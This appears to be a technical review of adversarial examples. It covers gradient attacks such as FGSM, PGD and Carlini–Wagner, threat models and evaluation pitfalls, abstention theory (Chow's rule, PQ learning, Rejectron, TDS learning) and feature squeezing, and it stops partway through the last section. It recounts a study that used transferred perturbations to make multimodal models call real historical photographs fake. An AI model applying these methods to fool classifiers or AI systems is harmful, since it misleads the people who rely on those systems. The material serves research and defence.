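# Detecting adversarial examples: refusal, extrapolation and adversarial training

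## Adversarial examples and the three ways to answer them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model fail. The best-known ones are photographs altered to fool an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category. An attacker changes the colour values of a picture by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a wrong label, often with high confidence. Spam emails padded with innocent words to get past a spam filter are also adversarial examples, as are malicious files edited to get past a virus scanner.

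The problem is old for this field and remains open. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing. They altered each one slightly so that public image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a vector of numbers) would place it close to the phrase "fake news". They then asked six widely used models, five times per picture, whether the picture was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in every trial. The attackers had no access to the models' internals and used methods roughly a decade old.

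### From spam filters to deep networks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first such work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied linear spam filters. These filters gave each word a weight, added up the weights and compared the sum with a threshold. A spammer could misspell the "bad" words and add "good" ones until the sum crossed the threshold and the message passed as legitimate, while keeping it readable. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier, which they attributed to its nonlinearity.

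But that strategy suited linear classifiers, and nobody had yet properly attacked a nonlinear one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues did so in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017). They used the gradient, which measures how fast a model's score changes with each input feature, to change the input step by step and lower its "malicious" score. Their main test also involved PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counting about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier, and the nonlinear ones were vulnerable too. An attacker who could not see the classifier and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

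Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what image networks learn, and gave it its name. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to see visible alterations to the objects or the background. Instead, for every network and picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

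Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The adversarial examples also transferred between classifiers. When Szegedy and colleagues fed examples made for one of six digit classifiers to another, the second misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair.

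### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is simple arithmetic in many dimensions. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε does the most damage by moving each one the full distance, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the input has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, the score shifts by

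ε · m · n

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. Suppose the weights have magnitude 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by 0.03. Each change shifts the score by only 0.0003, but all 3,072 shift it in the same direction, for a total of about 0.92. A picture that scored 0.5, on the correct side of a threshold at zero, then scores −0.42. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical combined effect is 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017. This is more than fifty times smaller than the attacker's shift, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw with noise.

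It is less clear whether the linear argument explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build networks largely from linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found some support for the argument in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. As they moved in a straight line from a picture to its adversarial version, the network's raw score for the wrong label rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that the same kind of path crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction does, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each input. The two findings are compatible, since the score can rise at a fairly steady rate even as the path crosses many pieces. The linear argument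 seems to explain well why attacks take little computation, but to describe deep networks poorly if taken literally.

### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies the linear recipe to a network. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for an input x with correct label y, and let θ be the network's parameters. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes one step uphill:

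x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, this caused one type of neural network to misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (A change of 0.25 would be large for a photograph, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.)

A single step works well only if the loss is close to linear over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps, each of size α, and recomputes the gradient every time:

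xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Π stands for projection. If a step carries the input outside the allowed region around the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses for each picture clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture does not rule out rare, much worse inputs that gradient methods do not reach.

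FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and maximise the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty that stays positive until the network's score for the attacker's chosen label exceeds its score for every other label. The attack uses binary search to look for the smallest constant at which it still succeeds. The attacker can also require the chosen label's score to exceed the others by a set margin.

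### Threat models

Claiming that a model is robust means little without specifying the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's goal depends on the setting. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, while in a targeted attack, they want a particular one. For a malware scanner, the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

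Capabilities are usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the threat model allows under some measure of distance. Three measures dominate:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many values change a little.
- L0 is the number of values (or pixels) changed, however large each change is.

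These budgets are more convenient than realistic. A malware author, for example, can change much of a program as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues defend the budgets as a minimum test. They argue that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will withstand one. Biggio and Roli add that real attackers have no reason to make the smallest possible change, and will instead try to make the model as confident as possible in its wrong answer, within whatever limits they face.

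A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters completely. A black-box attacker lacks this full knowledge, but may be able to query the model, or may build the attack on a substitute model and rely on transfer. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, by which defenders assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly assumes that the attacker knows at least the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model.

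An attacker's access to the network strongly affects the results. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacks with the correct labels) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 (the L∞ budget).

| Attack | Network used to build the attack | Accuracy |
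| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unmodified pictures | 86.0% |

A defender who ran only the last test would conclude that attacks cost almost nothing.

A static attack ignores the defence, even if the attacker knows about it, while an adaptive attack takes it into account. Against a detector, for example, the attacker can add the detector's score to the quantity that the search minimises, and so look for an input that gets past both the classifier and the detector. Testing a defence only against old attacks can be misleading. Defensive distillation, an early defence that retrained a network on the softened outputs of another, cut the success rate of existing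 attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded every time. Misleading results often come from gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The attacker can still find them by querying the model or using a substitute model.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences, even though their inventors had tried to evaluate them against adaptive attacks. A more recent survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), classifies any study that tests one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence as non-adaptive, and does not accept such a study as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

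### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlikely under the process that produced the training data. Many adversarial examples probably fit that description; Szegedy and colleagues pictured theirs as low-probability "pockets" near ordinary images. But an input can belong to either category without belonging to the other.

Pure random noise is out-of-distribution but not adversarial, because nobody has chosen it to mislead a classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of such noise to a digit classifier, it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them. Its average confidence in these errors was 92.8%.

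The malicious PDF files are an example of the reverse case. Biggio and colleagues gave one version of their attack a "mimicry" term, which rewards the search for moving towards regions where legitimate files are common. When the attack succeeds, the file carries a working exploit, but its keyword counts, which are the classifier's features, resemble those of ordinary documents. A test for strangeness that flags the noise can therefore still miss this file. The attacker cannot always achieve this, because the file has to stay malicious and some keywords cannot be removed.

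### How researchers measure success

A detector typically gives each input a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

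Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the false positive rate a user cares about. One detector might flag 80% of attacks with no false positives and then improve slowly as the false positive rate rises. Another's detection rate might climb steadily from zero to 100% as the false positive rate goes from zero to 20%. Both would have an AUROC of 0.9, but at a false positive rate of 0.5%, which Biggio and colleagues used for their PDF classifiers, the first would flag about 80% of attacks and the second 2.5%.

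The central measure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers usually can't compute this exactly, because they would have to check every allowed perturbation. Instead, they run an attack and report the model's accuracy under it, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results above, stronger attacks run directly on the same network lowered this bound from 56.1% to 45.8%.

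### The three answers

One answer to adversarial examples is to detect inputs that are adversarial or that lie outside the training region (the part of the input space where the training data support reliable predictions), and refuse to act on them. Supporters think it is easier to notice that an input is strange than to know the right response to it, but critics doubt that this holds against an attacker who knows the detector. Even when detection works, refusal turns away some legitimate inputs, which may be tolerable in a spam filter but dangerous in a moving car. A second answer is to train the model on attacks until it classifies them correctly. Its supporters have to show that this robustness carries over to attacks nobody has invented yet, or attackers can keep devising new ones that work. A third, more ambitious answer is to build models that extrapolate, so that their predictions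 stay right outside the training region and an attacker gains nothing by moving an input there. This depends on whether a model can learn the right rule from data that fit many rules.

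## The case for refusing inputs outside the training region

The argument for refusal is that a wrong answer can do far more harm than no answer. Outside the training region, several answers may fit the training data equally well, so a model that answers anyway is partly guessing. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets weather or road signs absent from its training. Handing control back to the driver usually does little harm, while a wrong decision could be fatal.

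### Irreversible mistakes

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Machine learning typically can't reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. Christiano proposes a form of adversarial training, because the agent in this model has no time to consult anyone before it acts. Others with the same worry conclude that the agent should stop and ask.

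*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try every kind of behaviour and learn from the bad results, which works only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. In the paper's model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner's score is the product of these chances. With a 99.9% chance per round, the product over 1,000 rounds is about 37%. The agent can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of policies that an ordinary online learner could learn, the agent can come close to the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. A follow-up, *Safe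 Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), adds the condition that the agent must identify unfamiliar situations accurately, or it will ask too much.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that chooses its actions cautiously. The agent assigns a probability to each of its world-models (hypotheses about how its environment works). It considers only the most probable models, enough to cover a set share of the total probability, such as 95%, and picks the course of action whose worst result under those models is best.

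Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08. A familiar action earns 0.6 under all three. An untried action earns 0.9 under the first two and nothing under the third. An agent that maximizes the average would try the new action, which averages at least 0.81. The pessimistic agent sticks to the familiar action because its worst case is 0.6, while the new action's is 0. When the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case, the agent lets the mentor decide.

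Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, never cause a given kind of event unless that kind of event has already happened. The designers do not need to know how to specify the event. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. Because the agent is intractable to compute in general, it is best read as a precise definition of caution.

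### Chow's rule

A practical system needs some way to decide when to refuse. The classic answer comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost c. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the cheapest policy is to

refuse when 1 − p > c

With c = 0.05, the classifier should refuse whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. It answers when the best label has a probability of 0.97 and refuses when that probability is 0.90. Suppose 90 easy inputs each have a 1% chance of error and 10 hard ones each have a 30% chance. Answering all 100 gives an expected loss of 3.9 (0.9 from the easy inputs and 3 from the hard ones), and refusing all of them gives a loss of 5. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers the easy inputs and refuses the hard ones, which reduces the expected loss to 1.4.

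A classifier that can refuse some inputs is called a selective classifier. If the probabilities used in the refusal rule are correct, no other policy has a lower expected loss. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so people usually use the model's own estimates instead, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes.

On adversarial examples, a network's confidence can be a poor guide to its chance of error. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled with altered digits was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. That puts the estimated chance of error at 2.4%, so Chow's rule with c = 0.05 would let the network answer. An attacker who knows the rule can also search for inputs that the network gets wrong with high confidence. Even without an attacker, the estimates come from training data, which do little to constrain them in regions where there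 are no data.

### Refusing wherever the data leave a doubt

A learner could check whether the training data determine an input's label, rather than rely on its own confidence. Suppose the true labels follow some rule from a known class, such as "positive inside an interval, negative outside". Many rules in the class may fit the training examples. The learner can safely answer when all the rules that fit give the input the same label, and otherwise it refuses.

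Refusing inputs outside the training region works well if the training data include positive examples. Suppose the positive inputs form an interval on a line, with training positives at 4, 5 and 6 and the nearest negatives at 2 and 9. The interval must then start between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A learner that refuses inputs in those two gaps will never make an error.

But if every training example is negative, the true interval might lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. Rules that fit the data then disagree about every point that isn't a training example, so the learner refuses almost every input. Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this can happen even when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

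In 1988 Rivest and Sloan defined reliable learning as making no errors and few refusals. Two years later Kivinen showed that under this definition even learning rectangles takes an exponential number of examples. In the later "knows what it knows" framework, inputs arrive one by one and the learner answers only when certain, and such a learner can't learn intervals on a line.

### PQ learning

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a learner can solve a version of the problem in which it may make a few errors and receives the unlabeled test inputs before choosing which to refuse.

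Goldwasser and colleagues use a detector for explicit images as their motivating example. Spammers get past such detectors with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture, so a defence that only covers tiny perturbations is of little use. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore put no limit on how test inputs may differ from training inputs, but they assume that the correct labelling rule stays the same.

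PQ learning takes its name from the two distributions involved. Training inputs come from P and test inputs from Q, and Q may be anything. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It outputs a classifier and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and refuses everything outside S. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(share of P refused) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ ε

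This has to hold for every P, every Q and every labelling rule in the class. Legitimate inputs come from P, so the share of P refused is the false positive rate.

It may seem odd to count refusals on P when the learner will face Q. But if Q has nothing in common with P, the right response may be to refuse all of it, so no fixed limit on refusals under Q is possible. There is a relative limit instead:

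(share of Q refused) ≤ (share of P refused) + |P − Q|

Here |P − Q| is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If an attacker replaces 10% of the test inputs and the learner refuses 2% of legitimate ones, it refuses at most 12% of the test set. If the attacker alters every input, even imperceptibly, the learner could refuse them all without violating the bound.

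#### Why the learner needs to see the test inputs

The interval with no positive examples shows how unlabelled test inputs help. Suppose there are 1,000 negative training examples and 1,000 test inputs. If the test inputs come from the same distribution, each gap between neighbouring training examples will hold about one, and the chance that any gap holds more than 20 is below one in a thousand. The learner can therefore refuse inputs only in gaps that hold more than 20 and answer "negative" everywhere else. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 20 errors, or 2%, wherever the attacker puts the test inputs. Without seeing the test inputs, the learner could not know which gap to refuse.

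The same idea deals with repetition. An attacker who finds one input that a 99.9% accurate classifier gets wrong can submit it 10,000 times, and the classifier will be wrong every time. A selective classifier that judges each input separately has the same problem, because if it accepts the input once, it will accept every copy. Each copy may look ordinary, and only the number of copies is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this can also happen without an attacker, as when scans showing COVID-19 began to reach systems trained on lung scans from before 2019.

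Because of this requirement, PQ learning is mainly suited to systems that process inputs in batches or can review past decisions. For example, an image service might answer immediately, run the full check overnight and then flag suspicious pictures for a person to review.

#### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, extends this reasoning from intervals to other classes of rules. It has four steps.

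1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible. (At the start, all test inputs are accepted.)
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test set, refuse every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
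4. Otherwise stop, and use h on whatever remains.

The search in step 2 needs only an ordinary training procedure. Rejectron builds a dataset that contains each training example n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each accepted test input once with the opposite of h's label. Because the training examples are repeated, a classifier that makes as few errors as possible on this dataset agrees with h on all of them and contradicts h on as many of the accepted test inputs as it can.

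Errors stay low because the true labelling rule, which also agrees with h on all the training examples, is one of the possible rivals. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set, the true rule would disagree with it on that many inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

Refusals are also limited. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round refuses a training example, which makes it unlikely that the final selector refuses many fresh inputs from the same source. The exact limit depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of points to which rules in the class can assign labels in every possible combination. (For intervals on a line d is 2: with three points, no interval can contain the outer two and miss the middle one.) Up to logarithmic factors, the share of legitimate inputs refused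 is at most d/(nε). Lowering ε reduces errors and raises refusals, and the two balance when ε = d/(nε), which gives

ε ≈ √(d/n)

The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier h and the algorithm, and who chooses the test inputs after h is fixed. This is a much stronger attacker than most defences face in experiments.

#### What the guarantee costs

When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the error shrinks in proportion to d/n, so doubling the data halves it. Under PQ learning, halving the error takes four times the data. For a class with d = 10 and 10,000 examples of each kind, the guarantee, including logarithmic factors, limits errors and refusals to about 17% each. With a million examples of each kind, both limits fall to about 2%.

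Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For some classes, no learner can bring errors plus refusals below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. The method is weaker on problems where machine learning already struggles because even the best rule in the class makes errors. If that rule errs on a fraction η of inputs in both training and testing, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

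#### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of eight lower-case handwritten letters, with 7,000 training examples of each. They used two test sets, and half of each consisted of ordinary letters. For the other half of the adversarial test, they imitated a spammer by finding one misclassified example of each letter and making 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 brightness steps out of 256. In the natural test, the other half consisted of capital letters.

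The experiments used the simplest form of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that ignores labels. It trains a model to tell training inputs from test inputs, then refuses any input that looks too much like a test input. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the test set and refused few ordinary letters in both tests. The experiments compared it with SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier at the time, which judges each input on its own.

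| Test inputs | Refused by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.9% | 0.81% |
| Half near-copies of errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals very well, but it refused near-copies hardly more often than ordinary letters and was wrong on them most of the time. This confirms the argument about repetition but provides little evidence about harder attacks, because thousands of almost identical pictures are easy to spot as a group. A simple search for duplicates would probably have caught them too. The experiment also used a simplified algorithm that the formal guarantee does not cover.

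### Putting a price on refusals

PQ learning limits errors and refusals separately, whereas Chow's rule gives each a cost and minimizes the total. Kalai and Kanade combined Chow's costs with the unlabelled test set. Their learner chooses its refusals to minimize the highest total cost possible under any rule that fits the training data. It can do this using only the training data and the unlabelled test set, without estimating probabilities.

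The interval example shows how the learner differs from one that refuses every doubtful input. Suppose there are 1,000 test inputs, one in each gap between negative training examples, and each refusal counts as 0.05 errors. Answering "negative" everywhere gives at most one error, because the true interval fits in one gap, while refusing everything counts as 50 errors. The learner therefore answers, although the data do not strictly determine any of the labels. If an attacker instead puts 200 test inputs in one gap, answering them could give 200 errors and refusing them counts as 10, so the learner refuses.

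With a refusal cost of α, the average cost per test input is at most

α · |P − Q| + (2d/n) · log₂ 3n

The first term is the loss that would come from refusing where the distributions do not overlap. The second is roughly the ordinary learning error. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 it is about 3%, much lower than the 17% above, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The √(d/n) barrier no longer applies because the learner does not have to limit refusals on P separately. The guarantee covers the average loss over random draws of the data. A limit that holds with high probability has to be looser by an amount proportional to α/√n.

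Both methods need a procedure that finds the best rule in the class for any labelled dataset. Finding it exactly is NP-hard even for many simple classes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Ordinary neural network training can replace this procedure, but the guarantees then no longer apply.

### Rejecting a whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced TDS learning, a coarser kind of refusal aimed at allowing efficient algorithms. A TDS learner must either reject the whole test set or accept it and output a classifier whose error on the test distribution is at most ε. If the training and test distributions are the same, it must accept with high probability.

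One way to refuse inputs outside the training region is to train a classifier, then find the region where other classifiers that fit about as well disagree with it. The learner accepts the whole test set if at most a fraction ε/2 of its inputs fall in that region, and otherwise rejects all of it. A modest number of strange inputs can therefore make the learner reject everyone else's inputs too.

TDS learning can be done efficiently in some cases. Researchers found fast TDS algorithms for halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat boundary, as the linear spam filters of the early 2000s did. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gave fast algorithms for some neural networks. These algorithms assume nothing about the test inputs, but they need the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

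#### The 2026 equivalence

It was unclear whether TDS learning is easier than PQ learning without such assumptions. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that it isn't, because an efficient algorithm for either one gives an efficient algorithm for the other. A PQ learner easily becomes a TDS learner, which can reject the test set if the PQ learner refuses too much of it, but it is surprising that a TDS learner can also be turned into a PQ learner.

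If a TDS learner accepts the test set, its classifier is accurate and there is no need to refuse anything. If it rejects, it has distinguished a set of m test inputs from a set of m training inputs, which it would accept. If we replace those training inputs with test inputs one at a time, the chance of acceptance falls overall, so at least one replacement must account for 1/m or more of the total fall. Putting an unknown input in that position gives a detector for single inputs, which is slightly better than chance at telling whether an input came from the training or the test distribution.

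Klivans and colleagues then combine many of these weak detectors to divide the input space into three kinds of region. They use the TDS learner's classifier in regions where the learner would accept, refuse regions that contain almost only test inputs, and assign any label in regions with almost no test inputs. Standard methods for combining weak detectors fail here because they reweight the data at each step. Even if the TDS learner accepts the reweighted data, its classifier may do badly on the real test inputs.

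This result suggests that TDS learning is hard for halfspaces. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) had linked PQ learning to a form of reliable learning that is hard even for very simple rules. For rules that require several conditions at once, such as "fever and cough", this reliable learning is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, which join such rules with "or". When Klivans and colleagues wrote, the problem of learning DNFs efficiently from arbitrary data had been open for decades. Every "and" rule is also a halfspace (it counts the conditions that hold and requires all of them), so the same difficulty applies to halfspaces and, by the equivalence, to TDS learning. An efficient algorithm for halfspaces with arbitrary training data may still exist, but finding one would also solve the DNF problem.

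#### How label queries help

Klivans and colleagues avoided this difficulty by letting the learner choose points and request their labels before it sees the test set. A direction w defines a halfspace through the origin, and the sign of w · x determines the label of a point x. If the learner generates random points from a Gaussian and averages those with a positive label, their mean lies in the direction of w.

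Suppose all inputs have length 1 and the learner's estimate of w is within γ/3 of its true value. The estimated score of any input is then off by at most γ/3. The learner answers if the estimated score is at least 2γ/3 from zero, since the error is too small to change the sign, and refuses if it is closer. If most inputs lie near the boundary, the learner could refuse nearly all of them. The algorithm therefore first applies a transformation that moves a reasonable share of the training inputs away from the boundary, handles those, and repeats this on the rest until only a fraction ε of the training inputs remain.

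The method is efficient for any training and test distributions, but it requires someone who can label arbitrary points. That is feasible when a slow but reliable test exists. It makes less sense for photographs, since a random array of pixels usually shows nothing to label.

### Iterative Chow filtering

The other way round the hardness result is to assume a convenient training distribution. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) do this in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, which gives the fastest known PQ algorithms for several classes. (The name refers to Chow's work on threshold functions in 1961, not to the refusal rule.)

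Their algorithm first trains a classifier on the labelled data. It then searches for low-degree polynomials that take much larger values on the test inputs than on the training inputs, treating the inputs classified as positive and negative separately. When it finds such a polynomial, it chooses a cut-off so that inputs with values above the cut-off are at least R times as common in the test set as in the training data, and refuses those inputs. It stops when it finds no polynomial with a large enough difference between the two sets.

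The filter checks for a large ratio of test density to training density because requiring a close match would be too strict. For example, training inputs might be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and test inputs between 0 and 1. The distributions differ, but the learner should still answer because every test input lies where training data are plentiful. The test inputs are only twice as dense there as the training inputs, so a filter with R = 20 would not refuse any of them.

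R also sets the balance between refusals and errors. Each filtering step removes at least R times as large a share of test inputs as of training inputs, so the learner refuses at most about 1/R of legitimate inputs. But a larger R also allows more errors on accepted test inputs, because error rates on the training data can be multiplied by up to R. With R = 20, the learner refuses at most about 5% of legitimate inputs. If the trained classifier and the best rule in the class each err on 0.1% of the training data, their combined 0.2% can add up to 4 percentage points to the error rate on accepted test inputs.

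The new algorithm can be exponentially faster than earlier PQ algorithms. For DNF formulas on uniformly random bit strings, the earlier algorithms' running time grew exponentially with roughly the square root of the formula's size. The new algorithm's exponent grows only with the square of the logarithm of the size, so PQ learning is now nearly as fast as ordinary learning for this problem. But the proofs require a training distribution on which polynomials behave well, such as a Gaussian, and a class of rules that low-degree polynomials can bound closely from above and below. There is little reason to expect photographs or text to satisfy these conditions.

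### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Goel and colleagues study a learner that, like a car or a chatbot, can't wait for a full test set. It receives inputs one at a time and must answer or refuse each before the next arrives. Some inputs come from a fixed clean distribution, and an attacker can inject any number of others. The learner is penalized for wrong answers on any input and for refusing clean inputs. After each round, it sees the correct label but never finds out whether the input was clean.

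An attacker can easily defeat a learner that can't refuse inputs. Suppose the learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. The attacker can keep causing errors by always choosing an input in the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie. The learner can't avoid these errors by picking out the injected inputs, because that is nearly impossible to do one input at a time.

The solution is for the learner to decide whether to refuse an input based on how much the label could reduce its uncertainty. The learner tracks all the rules that fit the labels so far and measures the uncertainty they leave. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were positive and how much if it were negative. If a lot would remain either way, it refuses. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty. If that prediction is wrong, the uncertainty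 falls by a fixed proportion, so the learner can't make many errors.

In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues improved this method in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. If the learner knows the clean distribution, the number of errors grows only with d · log T, where T is the number of inputs. For d = 10 and a million inputs, their formula gives at most 480 errors and, on average, at most two refusals of clean inputs, however many inputs the attacker injects.

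In practice the clean distribution is usually unknown, which makes the problem much harder. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proved that errors plus wrongful refusals must then grow at least in proportion to √T, even for some classes with d = 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm that works for every class with a finite VC dimension, and its total grows roughly as T to the power ¾. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), the best possible rate. For the same million inputs, √(dT) is about 3,200, up to a constant factor.

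That result applies to an attacker who fixes the injected inputs in advance. If the attacker instead reacts to the learner's answers, Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees only for certain classes, including linear classifiers. For linear classifiers, the limit on wrongful refusals grows with the fifth power of the number of features. With ten features, the limit is far above a million, so it guarantees nothing for a sequence of a million inputs. Researchers have also begun to extend refusal from single predictions to sequences of actions. For example, the SeqRejectron algorithm in *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets an agent trained by imitation stop partway through a task.

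## Detectors that examine the input itself

Formal guarantees for refusal require a full test set, a convenient training distribution or someone to label arbitrary points. Most working detectors lack these guarantees and refuse inputs with a high suspicion score. Some compute the score from the network's internal activations. Others use only the input's raw values, or the model's outputs on the input and on altered copies of it.

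### Feature squeezing

A pixel in an ordinary colour picture can take about 16 million values, far more than anyone needs to recognize a dog. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that attackers exploit this unnecessary detail, so removing it should change the model's answer to an adversarial picture much more than its answer to an ordinary one.

The feature-squeezing detector runs the classifier on the original picture and on several coarsened ("squeezed") copies. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the copy's label probabilities and the original's. This sum is the L1 distance, which ranges from 0 to 2. The detector refuses the picture if the largest distance exceeds a threshold.

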